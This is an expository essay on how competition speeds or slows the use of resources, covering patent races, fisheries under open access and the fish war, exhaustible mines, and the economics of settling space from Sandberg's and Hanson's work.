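A newcomer removes almost all of the monopolist's reason to go slowly, because the monopolist loses its 60 units anyway if the newcomer wins. With the costs in Loury's version, the monopolist chooses a pace of 3.51 and the newcomer 3.54. Removing the newcomer would slow the monopolist to about a third of its pace, a larger drop than for an agent with no old income to protect.

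The monopolist is still very slightly the slower of the two. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983), Reinganum proved that this holds in general when success depends on chance and the invention leaves the old technology unable to compete. She was answering Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, who had argued a year earlier that a monopolist would be faster.

Gilbert and Newbery considered an invention that leaves the old technology some value. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 as long as it has no competitor, but each firm earns 30 if a newcomer gets the patent. The newcomer will pay up to 30 for the patent. The monopolist will pay up to 70, the difference between 100 and 30, so it can outbid the newcomer. It would do so even if it had no use for the invention. Without the threat of entry, it would have no reason to buy the patent.

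This result depends on several assumptions, which Gilbert himself listed in a survey, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006). The highest spender must be nearly certain to win, and the patent must be the only way into the market. Salant (1982), in a comment on the original paper, argued that the result also fails if the winner can sell the patent. A newcomer that is better at research would then win the race and could sell the patent to the monopolist, so the monopolist would not need to outspend it. But Gilbert found examples where the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one and the monopolist invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate, even though success is uncertain.

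### Close races and clear leaders

In Loury's model, a firm that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that started this morning, so both keep racing until one succeeds by chance. Many real projects build on earlier progress, and in those a rival may matter a great deal or not at all.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models research as a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A firm with no rivals always takes one step at a time.

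Suppose the prize is worth 20 units, firms need four steps to win it, and in each period a firm can take one step for 1 unit or two steps for 3. A lone firm takes one step per period and spends 4 units over four periods. Two tied firms both take two steps per period, finish together after two periods and spend 12 units in total. If one firm is two steps ahead, the other drops out at once and the leader slows to one step per period. If the lead is only one step, the follower may quit or take two steps, and the leader sometimes takes two in case the follower does.

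The follower can catch up only because each firm learns of the other's progress one period late. As that delay shrinks toward zero, the firms race only when they are exactly tied, and any lead ends the contest. Better information about rivals can therefore reduce haste if one firm is ahead. This effect disappears if a lucky discovery can put the follower in front, because the follower then has a reason to stay in the race.

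*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, shows that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, and that when competition does affect the winner, it does so only in the first stage of the race. When the leader is behaving as if it were alone, removing its rival would change nothing, because the leader has already slowed down.

A leader can relax less when progress is uncertain. In a later paper by Harris and Vickers, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them closes. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987). But Gilbert's survey describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge and eases off, while the follower spends more to catch up.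 Whether the leader or the follower hurries more therefore depends on how much past work helps.

Experiments give these predictions mixed support. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people in races much like the one with steps, except that each player also benefited from the other's research. Effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. There was more waste in races with an even start than in those with an uneven start, but the uneven races also had some, contrary to the theory. In Daniel Zizzo's earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and effort mostly did not depend on the gap in the way Harris and Vickers had predicted.

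### When a sole owner is too slow

The owner of both projects did better than the two rivals because the prize equaled the full value of the result. If other people also benefit and the owner can't charge them, the owner will go more slowly than is best for everyone.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave reasons to expect this of research in particular. Information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge it until they see it, and once they've seen it, they can pass it on cheaply. For example, an inventor who finds that a metal resists heat also helps anyone who later tests similar metals, and no patent law could make all of them pay. Gilbert reports that most studies find that research earns a higher return for society than for those who fund it.

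Suppose the result is worth 300 to everyone together, though the winner still collects only 100. The best pace for each of the two projects is then 1.52. The sole owner's pace of 1.04 is too slow and loses about 2 units of the total value, while the rivals' pace of 3.54 is too fast and loses about 15. The race becomes the better arrangement only once the result is worth about 720, or seven times what the winner collects.

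That threshold assumes that the owner would pursue both projects, but it might not think of the second one. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) quotes the economist Suzanne Scotchmer's argument that a race can raise the chance of success when inventors have different ideas about how to solve the problem. A monopolist would also go more slowly than the owner in the example if it had existing income to protect or was more patient than the people waiting for the result.

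If the result harms others, the comparison reverses. An owner that collects 100 from a result worth only 20 to everyone combined already works too fast, and a rival would make it work even faster.

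## What sharing a stock does to the rate of use

In a race, one agent gets the whole prize, but when agents share a stock, such as the fish in a bay, each keeps what it takes and whatever is left may grow. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource because each unit one user takes is unavailable to the others. Users who take from the stock in haste also lose the growth it would have made if they had waited.

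### Why open access uses up the surplus

In the summer of 1951 the economist H. Scott Gordon studied the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for the Canadian government. He found that landings had not risen in years, although the number of fishermen and traps had grown a lot, and that the fishermen earned little (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2023, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*).

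Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, put this down to open access, in which anyone may use a resource and nobody answers for the effect on the others. In his model, a larger total catch means a smaller fish stock, and each boat's catch is proportional to the stock. Suppose that running a boat costs as much as 10 tons of fish a year, and that E boats together catch

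40E/(1 + E/10)

tons a year. (The numbers are invented, but the formula follows from his equations.)

Ten boats catch 200 tons of fish at a cost worth 100 tons, which leaves a surplus of 100. An eleventh boat would catch 19 tons and cost only 10, so its owner gains by joining. But the total catch rises by only 9.5 tons, less than the boat costs, because the other ten catch less. Boats keep joining until there are thirty. Each then catches 10 tons, which just covers its costs, so no surplus remains.

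A sole owner would stop at ten boats, because it would gain the catch of an eleventh but bear the resulting loss to the first ten. Its fish stock would also be twice as large.

A fisherman who understands this still can't fix it by catching less himself. *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) quotes a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon canneries by two US government biologists. They wrote that whatever fish a canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

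The surplus disappears completely only if the boats are all alike. Otherwise, fishermen with lower costs than others keep part of it. High costs also protect the stock, since nobody sends out a boat that would lose money. In a model by the economist Partha Dasgupta, open access ruins a commons only when there are many users relative to the cost of harvesting. A fall in that cost can therefore ruin a commons that had looked safe.

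### An owner who ignores next year

Gordon's model does not include time. Anthony Scott added it a year later in *The Fishery: The Objectives of Sole Ownership*. According to Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, Scott argued that a sole owner who cared only about the current season would move directly toward the same result as open access.

An extra boat does harm by leaving fewer fish for later seasons. Fishermen under open access ignore this harm because most of it falls on other people, and the short-sighted owner ignores it because it falls in the future. In both cases, a boat goes out whenever this season's catch covers its cost.

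An owner who cares about later seasons should leave a fish in the water if the future surplus it makes possible, discounted to the present, exceeds the surplus from catching it now. So ownership gives an agent a reason to conserve only to the extent that it values the future.

### The fish war

Open access is an extreme case, in which newcomers keep arriving as long as there is anything to gain. Many stocks have a few fixed users who know that their own catch affects how many fish there will be next year. Levhari and Mirman (1980) modeled two such users in *The Great Fish War*, motivated by disputes between countries over fishing rights.

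In each period the users take some of the stock, and the next period's stock is (what is left)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Without fishing, the stock settles at 1. Each user values a catch c at log c, so a 1% increase in the catch adds the same value whatever its size. Each user discounts the next period by a factor β. Fishing costs nothing.

Suppose users take fixed shares of the stock. If the stock is 1% larger today, today's catch is 1% larger, the next catch is about α% larger, the one after that α²% larger, and so on. The discounted gains add up to 1 + αβ + (αβ)² + ... = 1/(1 − αβ) times the value of a 1% larger catch today. Leaving 1% more today raises the next period's stock by α%, which is worth αβ/(1 − αβ) on the same scale.

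A sole owner therefore chooses its share s to maximize

log s + [αβ/(1 − αβ)]·log(1 − s)

and the best share is s = 1 − αβ.

Now let a second user take a share u. The first user maximizes the same expression with 1 − s − u in place of 1 − s, which gives s = (1 − αβ)(1 − u). It takes the same fraction as a sole owner would, but of what the other user leaves. Both users reason this way, so each takes (1 − αβ)/(2 − αβ), and together they take

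2(1 − αβ)/(2 − αβ)

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, a sole owner takes 52.5% of the stock each period, and two users together take 68.9%. The same steps work for any number of users. The table shows the steady-state stock and catch as percentages of the unfished stock.

| Users | Share taken each period | Long-run stock | Long-run catch | Discount factor of a sole owner who takes the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
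| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5 | 24.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 68.9% | 31.1 | 21.4 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 76.8% | 23.2 | 17.8 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 91.7% | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.17 |

The sole owner takes the smallest share of the stock and catches the most fish in the long run. If a second user arrives at the sole owner's fishery, the total catch rises from 24.9 to 32.7, then falls to 26.5 and 23.8, and stays below its original level in every later period. Even counting the early gains, each user is as badly off as if it received half the sole owner's catch, less 10.5%, in every period.

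In the fishery, cutting the number of users from ten to two recovers about four fifths of the lost catch, whereas in the patent races most of the savings came from removing the last rival. A policy that reduces competition without eliminating it may therefore help a fishery considerably, even though it would do little for a patent race.

The last column shows the shared-stock version of the puzzle at the deposit. A sole owner with a discount factor of 0.62 takes 68.9% of the stock each period, and so do two users together if each has a factor of 0.95. Because these shares are constant, the catch and the stock match exactly in every period. An observer who knew only the catch and the stock could not tell whether the fishery had two patient users or one impatient one.

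Only the patient pair wastes anything, and removing one of the two raises the long-run catch from 21.4 to 24.9.

A rival in a race adds its completion rate to the discount rate. In the fish war, a second user changes the effective discount factor from β to β/(2 − αβ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, this is like raising the discount rate from 5% to 47% per period. With the same α, even two almost perfectly patient users together behave like a sole owner with a discount factor of about 0.67.

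### Rivals who hold back

The fish war result depends on how each user responds to the other. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, suppose instead that each user commits at the start to a list of catches for all future periods. The two users then take 52.5% between them, the same as a sole owner would.

In the original game, if one user leaves an extra fish, the other takes 34% of whatever it grows into. If the other user follows a fixed plan instead, they take nothing extra, and the user who left the fish gets the whole benefit. The damage therefore comes from the other user's reaction to a larger stock, not from their presence alone.

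Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask each fishing company for a binding plan and penalize departures from it. No company would gain by breaking its plan if the others kept to theirs. The scheme assumes that there are no unexpected natural changes and that the companies don't also affect one another through the price of fish. The first assumption is hard to accept for a real fishery, where a plan made ten years ago could require catching more fish than are left.

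Users who remember what happened can also restrain each other by threats. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied agreements in which both users return permanently to the fish war if either takes too much. With α = 0.5, this threat can sustain the sole owner's catch if the discount factor is above about 0.55. Two users with a factor of 0.95 could therefore keep their combined catch at the sole owner's level, in which case removing one of them would not reduce it.

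Rivals may even take too little. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) found an example in which the users keep the stock larger than is best for them, although they respond only to its current size. This could happen if each user takes little while the stock is above some level and as much as possible once it falls below. No user then wants to push the stock below that level, even if a sole owner would let it fall further. Dutta and Sundaram also proved that in games of this type the users always end up worse off than they could be. Removing a rival from their example would raise the value of the fishery by speeding up its use.

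The theory predicts less as economists find more equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no user gains by departing alone. Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, proved that there are infinitely many if the stock is productive enough. All of them eventually lead to overuse, but some first keep the stock close to the efficient level for as long as you like.

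Akao and Sorger (2012) showed in *On the sustainability of a common property resource* that nearly any path of the stock is an equilibrium of some game that meets the usual assumptions of economics. They also describe a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which rivals preserve a stock that they would use up if they cooperated. These results apply when the set of users is fixed. Under open access, newcomers would undermine any restraint of this kind.

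Such examples rule out the general claim that an agent uses a shared stock faster than it would use its own. They don't show that rivals usually hold back, and some of them need specially constructed preferences or very impatient users.

### Owners who finish off the stock

The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that even a sole owner of a fishery might do best to catch every last fish. This refuted a 1962 study of Pacific halibut by James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner, which had concluded that a private owner would never push a stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, whatever the owner's discount rate.

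Clark treated fish in the sea as an investment. Suppose a whale population can grow by at most g a year, that its growth slows as it approaches the largest number K the ocean can feed, and that whales cost the same to catch however few are left. The owner should reduce the population x until the extra growth from one more whale matches the discount rate r:

g(1 − 2x/K) = r

If g is 3% and r is 1%, the owner keeps a third of K. If r is 8%, no population satisfies the equation, because even the fastest-growing population yields a lower return than the owner requires. In that case, if the last whale sells for more than it costs to catch, the owner makes the most money by killing all the whales and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

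Whales usually become harder to find as their numbers fall, which gives the owner a reason to stop earlier. Munro and Sumaila give Clark's stricter condition for hunting to extinction in this case: the last whale must still be profitable to catch, and the discount rate must be more than twice the maximum growth rate. The owner with an 8% discount rate meets that condition too, so driving off competing whalers would not save these whales.

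Some stocks survive under a sole owner but die out when rivals share them. Amir and Nannerup consider a stock in which whatever the users leave grows by a fixed percentage each period. With a discount factor of 0.95, a sole owner leaves 95% of the stock each period and two rivals leave 90.5%. If the growth is 12%, the stock increases in both cases, and if it is 4%, the stock dies out in both. At 8%, the sole owner's stock increases by 2.6% per period, while the rivals' stock shrinks by 2.3%. Removing the rival saves the stock only when the growth is between about 5.3% and 10.5%.

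An owner who takes over late may also have little reason to conserve. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considered species that die out below some minimum number. If the initial stock is small enough, a sole owner does best to harvest it to extinction at any discount rate. If rivals have already run such a stock down, it may not recover even under one patient agent.

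Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. In 2007 Quentin Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science* that in real fisheries the most profitable stock is larger than the one with the biggest sustainable catch, and that owners would not cause extinction even with high discount rates. Clark and colleagues replied in 2010. Much of the argument is about how the catch depends on fishing effort and on the stock, each raised to some power. Extinction can be the best choice only if the two powers add up to 1 or less, and then only at certain prices and costs. Grafton's own estimates for one of the fisheries add up to exactly 1. Fish that gather in dense schools are the most likely to be fished to extinction, because they remain cheap to catch when few are left.

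### Separate mines

Ore doesn't grow back, so its owner can only choose when to dig it up. In 1931 Harold Hotelling worked out how prices must change for owners to be willing to spread their digging over time. An owner can sell a ton today and earn interest on the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it next year. If the price minus the cost of extraction grows by less than the interest rate, everyone wants to sell now, and if it grows by more, everyone wants to wait. Owners sell in both years only if it grows at exactly the interest rate. Economists call this Hotelling's rule.

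Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that competing mine owners may dig at exactly the same rate as a monopolist, although people often assume they dig faster. Suppose that 100 tons of ore have to last two years, extraction is free, interest is 10%, and a 1% higher price always cuts sales by about 2%. With many owners, the price must be 10% higher in the second year, so they sell about 55 tons in the first year and 45 in the second.

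A monopolist instead considers how much one more ton adds to its income, after allowing for the lower price on everything else it sells. With these buyers, that amount is always half the price. When the price rises by 10%, so does half the price, so the monopolist also sells 55 tons and then 45. A monopolist in ordinary goods raises its profit by selling less in total, but this one eventually sells its whole fixed stock. It can only shift sales between years, and doing so here would not raise its profit.

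The equality depends on extraction costing nothing and on buyers' sensitivity to price staying constant. If extraction costs something, or if buyers become more sensitive to price as substitutes appear, the monopolist extracts more slowly. If buyers become less sensitive, the monopolist would like to extract faster, but speculators who can store the ore cheaply would buy it up and prevent that. Stiglitz also noted that oil companies expecting a government to seize their wells would pump too fast, with or without competitors.

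Stiglitz's competitors each own a separate mine, so none of them can lose ore by waiting. When two companies pump from the same oil pool, a company that waits can lose oil to the other. The fish war formulas with α = 1 describe a shared pool that doesn't grow. At a discount factor of 0.95, a sole owner uses 5% of the remaining oil each period, while two users together take 9.5%. Half the oil is gone in about 7 periods with two users, compared with about 14 with a sole owner.

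Competition speeds up pumping here because the companies draw from the same oil. Competing only for customers does not necessarily speed it up. An agent that wants a resource for its own use has no customers, so removing a rival changes its pace only if that rival could have reached the stock.

### Telling rivalry from impatience

If 68.9% of a stock is caught each period and α is 0.5, there could be two patient users or one impatient owner. A catch below two thirds would have ruled out the ordinary fish war, in which two users together take more than that however patient they are, but not rivals who hold back under a threat.

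The most direct test is to remove one user and make sure the other knows no replacement is coming. A patient user who was in a fish war will reduce the total catch to 52.5%, while one whose own discount factor is 0.62 will settle at 68.9%. If removal isn't possible, the analyst can give one user a similar stock that nobody else can reach and see how it uses that stock.

One test keeps the rival in place but requires both users to fix all their catches in advance. The patient pair will then cut their total from 68.9% to 52.5%. A lone impatient owner bound in the same way will not change its catches, because without surprises it loses nothing by planning ahead.

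The analyst can also compare catches with what a model predicts at different levels of patience, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) did for language-model agents. This may work with two stocks that grow differently, but one stock is not enough because some discount factor will always fit a sole owner to the data. For example, when α is 0.5, two users with a discount factor of 0.95 together take about the same share of the stock as a sole owner with a factor of 0.62. When α is 0.8, the two users take 38.7% and the sole owner takes 50.2%, because the more patient users respond more strongly to the better investment.

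## Expansion into space: what speed costs and what rivals would burn

Two companies pumping from the same oil pool hurry because each can take whatever oil the other leaves. In space, the resource is the matter and energy of unclaimed stars, which an agent has to travel to reach. Faster travel takes more energy, so an agent in a hurry uses up part of what it is trying to collect.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asked what a civilization should do if it wants to settle as much of the universe as possible, as fast as possible. He assumed that nothing travels faster than light and that the civilization has mature technology, which can turn mass into energy and build probes that copy themselves from material they find on arrival. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, even a probe moving at almost the speed of light could never reach anything that is now more than about 15 billion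 light-years away.

### How long a lone expander can wait

Suppose one agent has the whole reachable region to itself. Measured in today's distances, the region's radius shrinks by one light-year each year, so its volume falls by about one part in 5 billion. The region contains several billion galaxies, so the agent loses roughly one galaxy for each year it delays.

Like the leak in the reservoir, this loss raises the agent's discount rate, but only by 0.00000002 percentage points. Unused starlight matters even less to an agent that can convert mass directly into energy, because the Sun turns only about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass into light each year.

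But one galaxy a year is still an enormous loss in absolute terms. If waiting saved only the resources needed for a few probes, the agent should leave at once. Waiting makes sense when it improves the agent's prospects across the whole region. For example, it would be worth waiting up to about 5,000 years to reduce the chance of losing everything by one in a million.

Better probes can justify a long wait too. A probe that travels a billion light-years at nearly the speed of light takes about a billion years, so making it one part in a billion faster saves a year. Sandberg concludes that such an improvement is worth waiting a year for. In general, it pays to wait d years for an increase in speed from v₁ to v₂ if

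L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where L is the distance in light-years and the speeds are fractions of the speed of light.

Increasing a probe's speed from 80% to 80.1% of the speed of light shortens the trip to a galaxy a billion light-years away by 1.6 million years, so it is worth waiting up to that long for the improvement. The same improvement is worth a wait of up to 3,900 years for the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, and less than three days for the nearest star. A lone agent should therefore set out for the nearest stars early and keep improving the probes meant for distant galaxies. Once its technology can't get any better, it no longer has this reason to wait.

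All this applies only to an agent that hardly discounts the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a star that takes 1,000 years to reach is worth less than 1/20,000 as much as one the agent could have today. An agent with that discount rate would hurry to the nearest stars and ignore the rest, with or without rivals.

### What extra speed buys

A lone agent that doesn't care when it gets its resources still has a reason to send fast probes. Galaxies recede while the probes travel, so faster probes reach more of them.

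For each speed, the table gives the kilograms of mass turned into energy at launch per kilogram of cargo. The figures include the fuel that the probe carries for braking, and are calculated for a perfect rocket, which turns all of its fuel into light. The last column is for probes that stop along the way to refuel and speed up again.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Mass converted per kg of cargo | Time to travel 1 million light-years | Share of the reachable region |
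|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 kg | 2,000,000 years | 13% |
| 80% | 2 kg | 1,250,000 years | 51% |
| 99% | 86 kg | 1,010,000 years | 97% |
| 99.9% | 955 kg | 1,001,000 years | 99.7% |

Traveling at 99% of the speed of light instead of 80% takes 43 times as much energy and nearly doubles the volume the agent can reach. Going up to 99.9% multiplies the energy by another 11 and adds less than 3% to the volume. Even this may be worthwhile when a few tons of cargo can claim a galaxy. None of this energy is wasted, since an agent with no rivals would also choose to use it.

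Refueling stops extend a probe's range because the universe's expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. In calculations that Stuart Armstrong made for Sandberg, a probe launched at half the speed of light and left to coast reaches about 4 billion light-years. If it stops every billion years to return to full speed, it reaches about 7.5 billion, and so can access more than six times the volume. The stops help less at higher speeds.

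Rockets with less efficient engines need far more fuel to brake from the same speed. By the same report's formula, a fusion rocket braking from half the speed of light has to start with about 100 times the mass of its cargo. From 80% it needs about 10,000 times, and from 99% nearly 5 billion times. An agent with fusion rockets would probably settle for a lower speed, unless it could brake another way. On the longest trips, the expansion of the universe provides some of the braking without using fuel.

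### Gathering nearby resources first

An agent can also arrive sooner by taking a detour first. Sandberg gives an example with a destination 200 light-years away. One group immediately uses most of a solar system's resources to send probes at 83% of the speed of light, and they arrive after 240 years. A second group can reach only 55%, so a direct trip would take 361 years. If the second group first settles nearby stars and then uses their resources for a faster launch, it arrives after 214 years.

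If the second group gathers energy for less than 7 years, it has too little to catch up, and if it gathers for more than 40, the first group's head start is too long. Gathering energy first helps even more over longer distances, because the extra speed has more time to make up for the delay.

The second group would save 147 years even if the first group did not exist. This is why Sandberg thinks an initial expansion to nearby resources is rational for a species with no competitors. Omohundro's chess robot had much the same reason to get computers early.

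The detour is worthwhile only up to a point. New resources don't help until the agent has turned them into launch energy, which Armstrong and Sandberg had earlier estimated would take about 40 years. Dust, radiation and heat also limit how fast a probe can go, and once the agent has enough energy to reach that limit, more energy adds little speed.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

An agent that collects energy quickly doesn't have to use it quickly. Sandberg holds that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. The figure comes from the aestivation hypothesis, which he proposed with Armstrong and Milan Ćirković. The hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, is that advanced civilizations may be lying dormant until the universe is colder.

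The argument rests on Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. This minimum is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's waste heat. Empty space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and the expansion of the universe will eventually cool it to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. If the computer has to release its heat into space, the same store of energy will then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it would now.

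The wait would be more than a trillion years. The temperature will eventually halve about every 12 billion years, so the number of possible erasures grows by roughly 6 billionths of a percent a year. An agent that discounts the future faster than that would rather compute now, and this includes almost every agent that economists would call patient.

The physicist Charles Bennett, with Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel, disputed the gain from waiting. They objected that a computer doesn't have to release its waste into empty space. The universe today is full of matter far from equilibrium, which can absorb the disorder from erased bits, one bit for each bit erased. That rate will be the same in a trillion years, so waiting for a colder sky doesn't improve it.

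If the objection is right, a lone agent loses nothing by computing early, and gains only if it prefers early results. If the original argument is right, the largest loss that rivals could cause would come from fear of theft and have little to do with fuel. An agent with that fear might use its energy at once and give up nearly all the computation it could have had by waiting.

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize claimed resources, so his calculations leave out theft. A defender that can turn matter into energy can destroy what it owns before an invader gets it, and the invader would then have used up resources on the attack and gained none. This would deter an invader that only wanted resources, but one that wanted the defender gone might attack anyway.

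### Hanson's frontier

The best-known argument that rivals would waste much of the universe is by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he imagines colonists who hop between "oases" such as stars. A colony lands, grows for a while and then launches "seeds", most of which may die on the way. An empty oasis belongs to whoever arrives first.

The colonists choose how long to wait before launching, how fast the seeds fly, how far they go and how much protection they carry. If a colony has R resources to spend, a seed costs C, and A seeds have to leave for one to survive the trip, then each colony produces on average

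G = R/(C·A)

new colonies. A longer wait increases R. A faster seed costs more, so it increases C, and a longer trip increases A.

For example, suppose a colony can build one seed every ten years, one seed in ten survives, and each hop covers 10 light-years and takes 20 years. A colony that waits 100 years launches ten seeds, of which one survives on average, and its descendants advance 10 light-years every 120 years. A colony that waits 200 years launches twenty seeds, of which two survive on average, but its descendants advance only 10 light-years every 220 years.

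After 1,320 years, the slower line has 64 colonies in its latest generation, 60 light-years from home. The faster line has an average of one, 110 light-years from home. A colony that waited only 90 years would spread even faster, but it would leave fewer than one survivor per generation, so its line would tend to die out.

In Hanson's model, the colonists at the leading edge are therefore those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. If colonists at the edge were multiplying, some could pull ahead by giving up part of that growth for more speed. This continues until G equals 1, when only one seed from each oasis survives to settle a new oasis. A colony at the edge then puts everything it can into seeds, leaving nothing for other purposes.

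Tough seeds are very valuable under these conditions. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the risk per light-year raises that to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. Colonists should therefore be willing to devote a lot of resources to protecting their seeds.

None of this requires the colonists to be impatient. Hanson finds that colonists in a steadily advancing wave will wait any length of time for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, and that in some cases they should not launch until growth at home slows. He therefore suggests that they would not leave our solar system until economic growth, which has so far tended to speed up, begins to slow.

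The result assumes that colonists differ in their values or can change, that each colony is free to act on its own values, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The process must also last long enough for the fastest lines to take over the edge.

The first assumption would fail if a singleton could copy its goals exactly, and the second would fail if it kept control of its colonies. The singleton would have to arrange either one before the expansion started.

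### How many generations there would be

Selection needs many generations to work, and the number of generations in an expansion depends on how far a single probe can travel. *Eternity in six hours* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) describes a very different expansion, which takes about two generations. One solar system sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and those probes send others to the stars around them. The title refers to the time the Sun takes to give off about enough energy for the expansion.

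Suppose a design change gives a probe 0.1% more descendants per generation. After two generations, the new design's advantage is 0.2%. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations, and by then the new design is about 22,000 times as common relative to the old one as it was at the start.

Refueling stops would add back some generations. Sandberg suggests that stops around 330 million light-years apart may be reasonable, which would mean about 47 stops on the way to the edge of the reachable region. After 47 generations, the same design would have gained less than 5%. Selection this weak would have little effect, though a larger advantage per generation could still matter.

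Probes may also change less than living things do. A computer can store several copies of its instructions and compare them, so errors need not build up from one generation to the next. But colonies that run for millions of years might revise their goals deliberately, or begin with different goals because different groups launched them.

Agents with other goals can also expand as fast as pure expanders and use the resources later. The instructions to stop and do something else would add very little mass to a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after travelling 10 billion light-years. Accidents over that distance would probably matter much more than this delay.

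This strategy requires an agent to compete as hard as anyone for billions of years and then stop, which is easier to program into a probe than to expect of a human society. It also protects the agent's share of the resources better than it protects the resources themselves. If two patient agents each burn a tenth of their stars to keep up with each other, both keep their goals but lose that tenth.

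Hanson's model does not estimate how large that fraction would be, but Hanson expects the frontier to leave behind large quiet regions with vast unused resources, because stragglers would rather catch up than begin slow extraction projects. A colony that used all of its star's light for a century before moving on would consume only about a hundred-millionth of the light a Sun-like star gives off in its lifetime. The loss could be far greater if colonists had a quick way to turn a whole star into energy.

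### When two groups start from the same place

Sandberg also considers two groups that leave the same place at the same time. If each knows what resources the other has, the richer one wins everything, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets and use its extra resources to make the probes faster.

The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there, but the richer group could do the same if it knew the plan. The poorer group therefore has to rely on surprise. Without surprise, it has no reason to compete, as in the patent races where any known lead ended the contest.

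Even rivals may have good reason to wait. If one group launches probes now at 95% of the speed of light, and another launches at 99% a thousand years later, the early probes arrive first at stars within about 23,500 light-years. The later ones arrive first everywhere beyond that, including distant galaxies.

Sandberg therefore expects that rational competing groups might all wait until their technology is mature. The weaker group would then be sure to lose, so it may prefer to launch early and in secret. The stronger group can respond by covering the safe targets and leaving the weaker group only risky ones. The weaker group might then launch probes that are likely to fail, which a lone agent would have no reason to do.

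### How much energy speed can burn

The rivals in such a race would keep adding speed until their probes could no longer survive it. At these speeds, the thin gas between the stars hits a probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one meter across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A thin rod pointed in the direction of travel could reach about 99.995% of the speed of light.

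We can estimate roughly how much matter it would take to send one probe at this speed to every star within reach. Suppose each probe carries 500 tons of cargo and has a perfect rocket for braking. The rocket and its fuel make the probe about 200 times as heavy as its cargo, and launching it takes energy equivalent to about 100 times the probe's total mass. Each probe therefore uses up about 10 million tons of matter.

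There are perhaps 10²² stars in the reachable universe. Sending one probe to each would use up the equivalent of about 50 Suns, or one part in 200 billion billion of what the probes could claim. Two rivals each doing this would use up about 100 Suns. The agent would first have to collect most of this energy from nearby stars, and real machines would lose some of it, but the total could be many times larger and still be a tiny fraction of what the probes could claim.

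Even much higher speeds would not change the conclusion by themselves. The volume of space an agent must harvest grows in proportion to the energy it needs, so the radius grows only with the cube root of that energy. Sandberg considered a launch so energetic that light left over from the Big Bang would turn into particles as it struck the probe. For that launch, the agent would have to harvest a sphere only 464 times as wide as for a launch at 87% of the speed of light.

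He therefore rejects the view that settling space quickly would waste a significant share of its resources. He makes two exceptions, both involving sending enormous numbers of probes.

One is a route so dangerous that almost no probe survives. If one in a thousand gets through, the agent has to send about a thousand to expect one arrival. It has to send about a million to cover twice the distance, and about a billion to cover three times the distance. Removing the agent's rivals wouldn't reduce these losses.

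The other exception is competition at the speed limit. When both sides' probes are already as fast as they can be, neither side can win by adding speed, but one might win by sending more probes, since each is another chance to get to the target first. A lone agent would need only enough probes to be fairly sure that one arrived, so any extra probes would be waste caused by the rival.

Speed might also burn a lot of matter if a fast-moving fleet collected gas and dust on the way to build more ships without stopping. The fleet would have to accelerate everything it picked up. Even a perfect rocket that uses the collected matter as its own fuel leaves only one kilogram in 14 at 99% of the speed of light, and one in 45 at 99.9%. If many such fleets swept up most of the matter in their path, they would destroy most of it. The space between galaxies is nearly empty, so it is unclear whether they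 could collect enough to make this worthwhile.

### A contest for the next galaxy

A simple contest shows how much rivals might burn if extra spending did increase their share. Two agents each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Agent A burns an amount c_A of what it has and agent B burns c_B, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. Agent A ends up with

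0.5 − c_A + c_A/(c_A + c_B)

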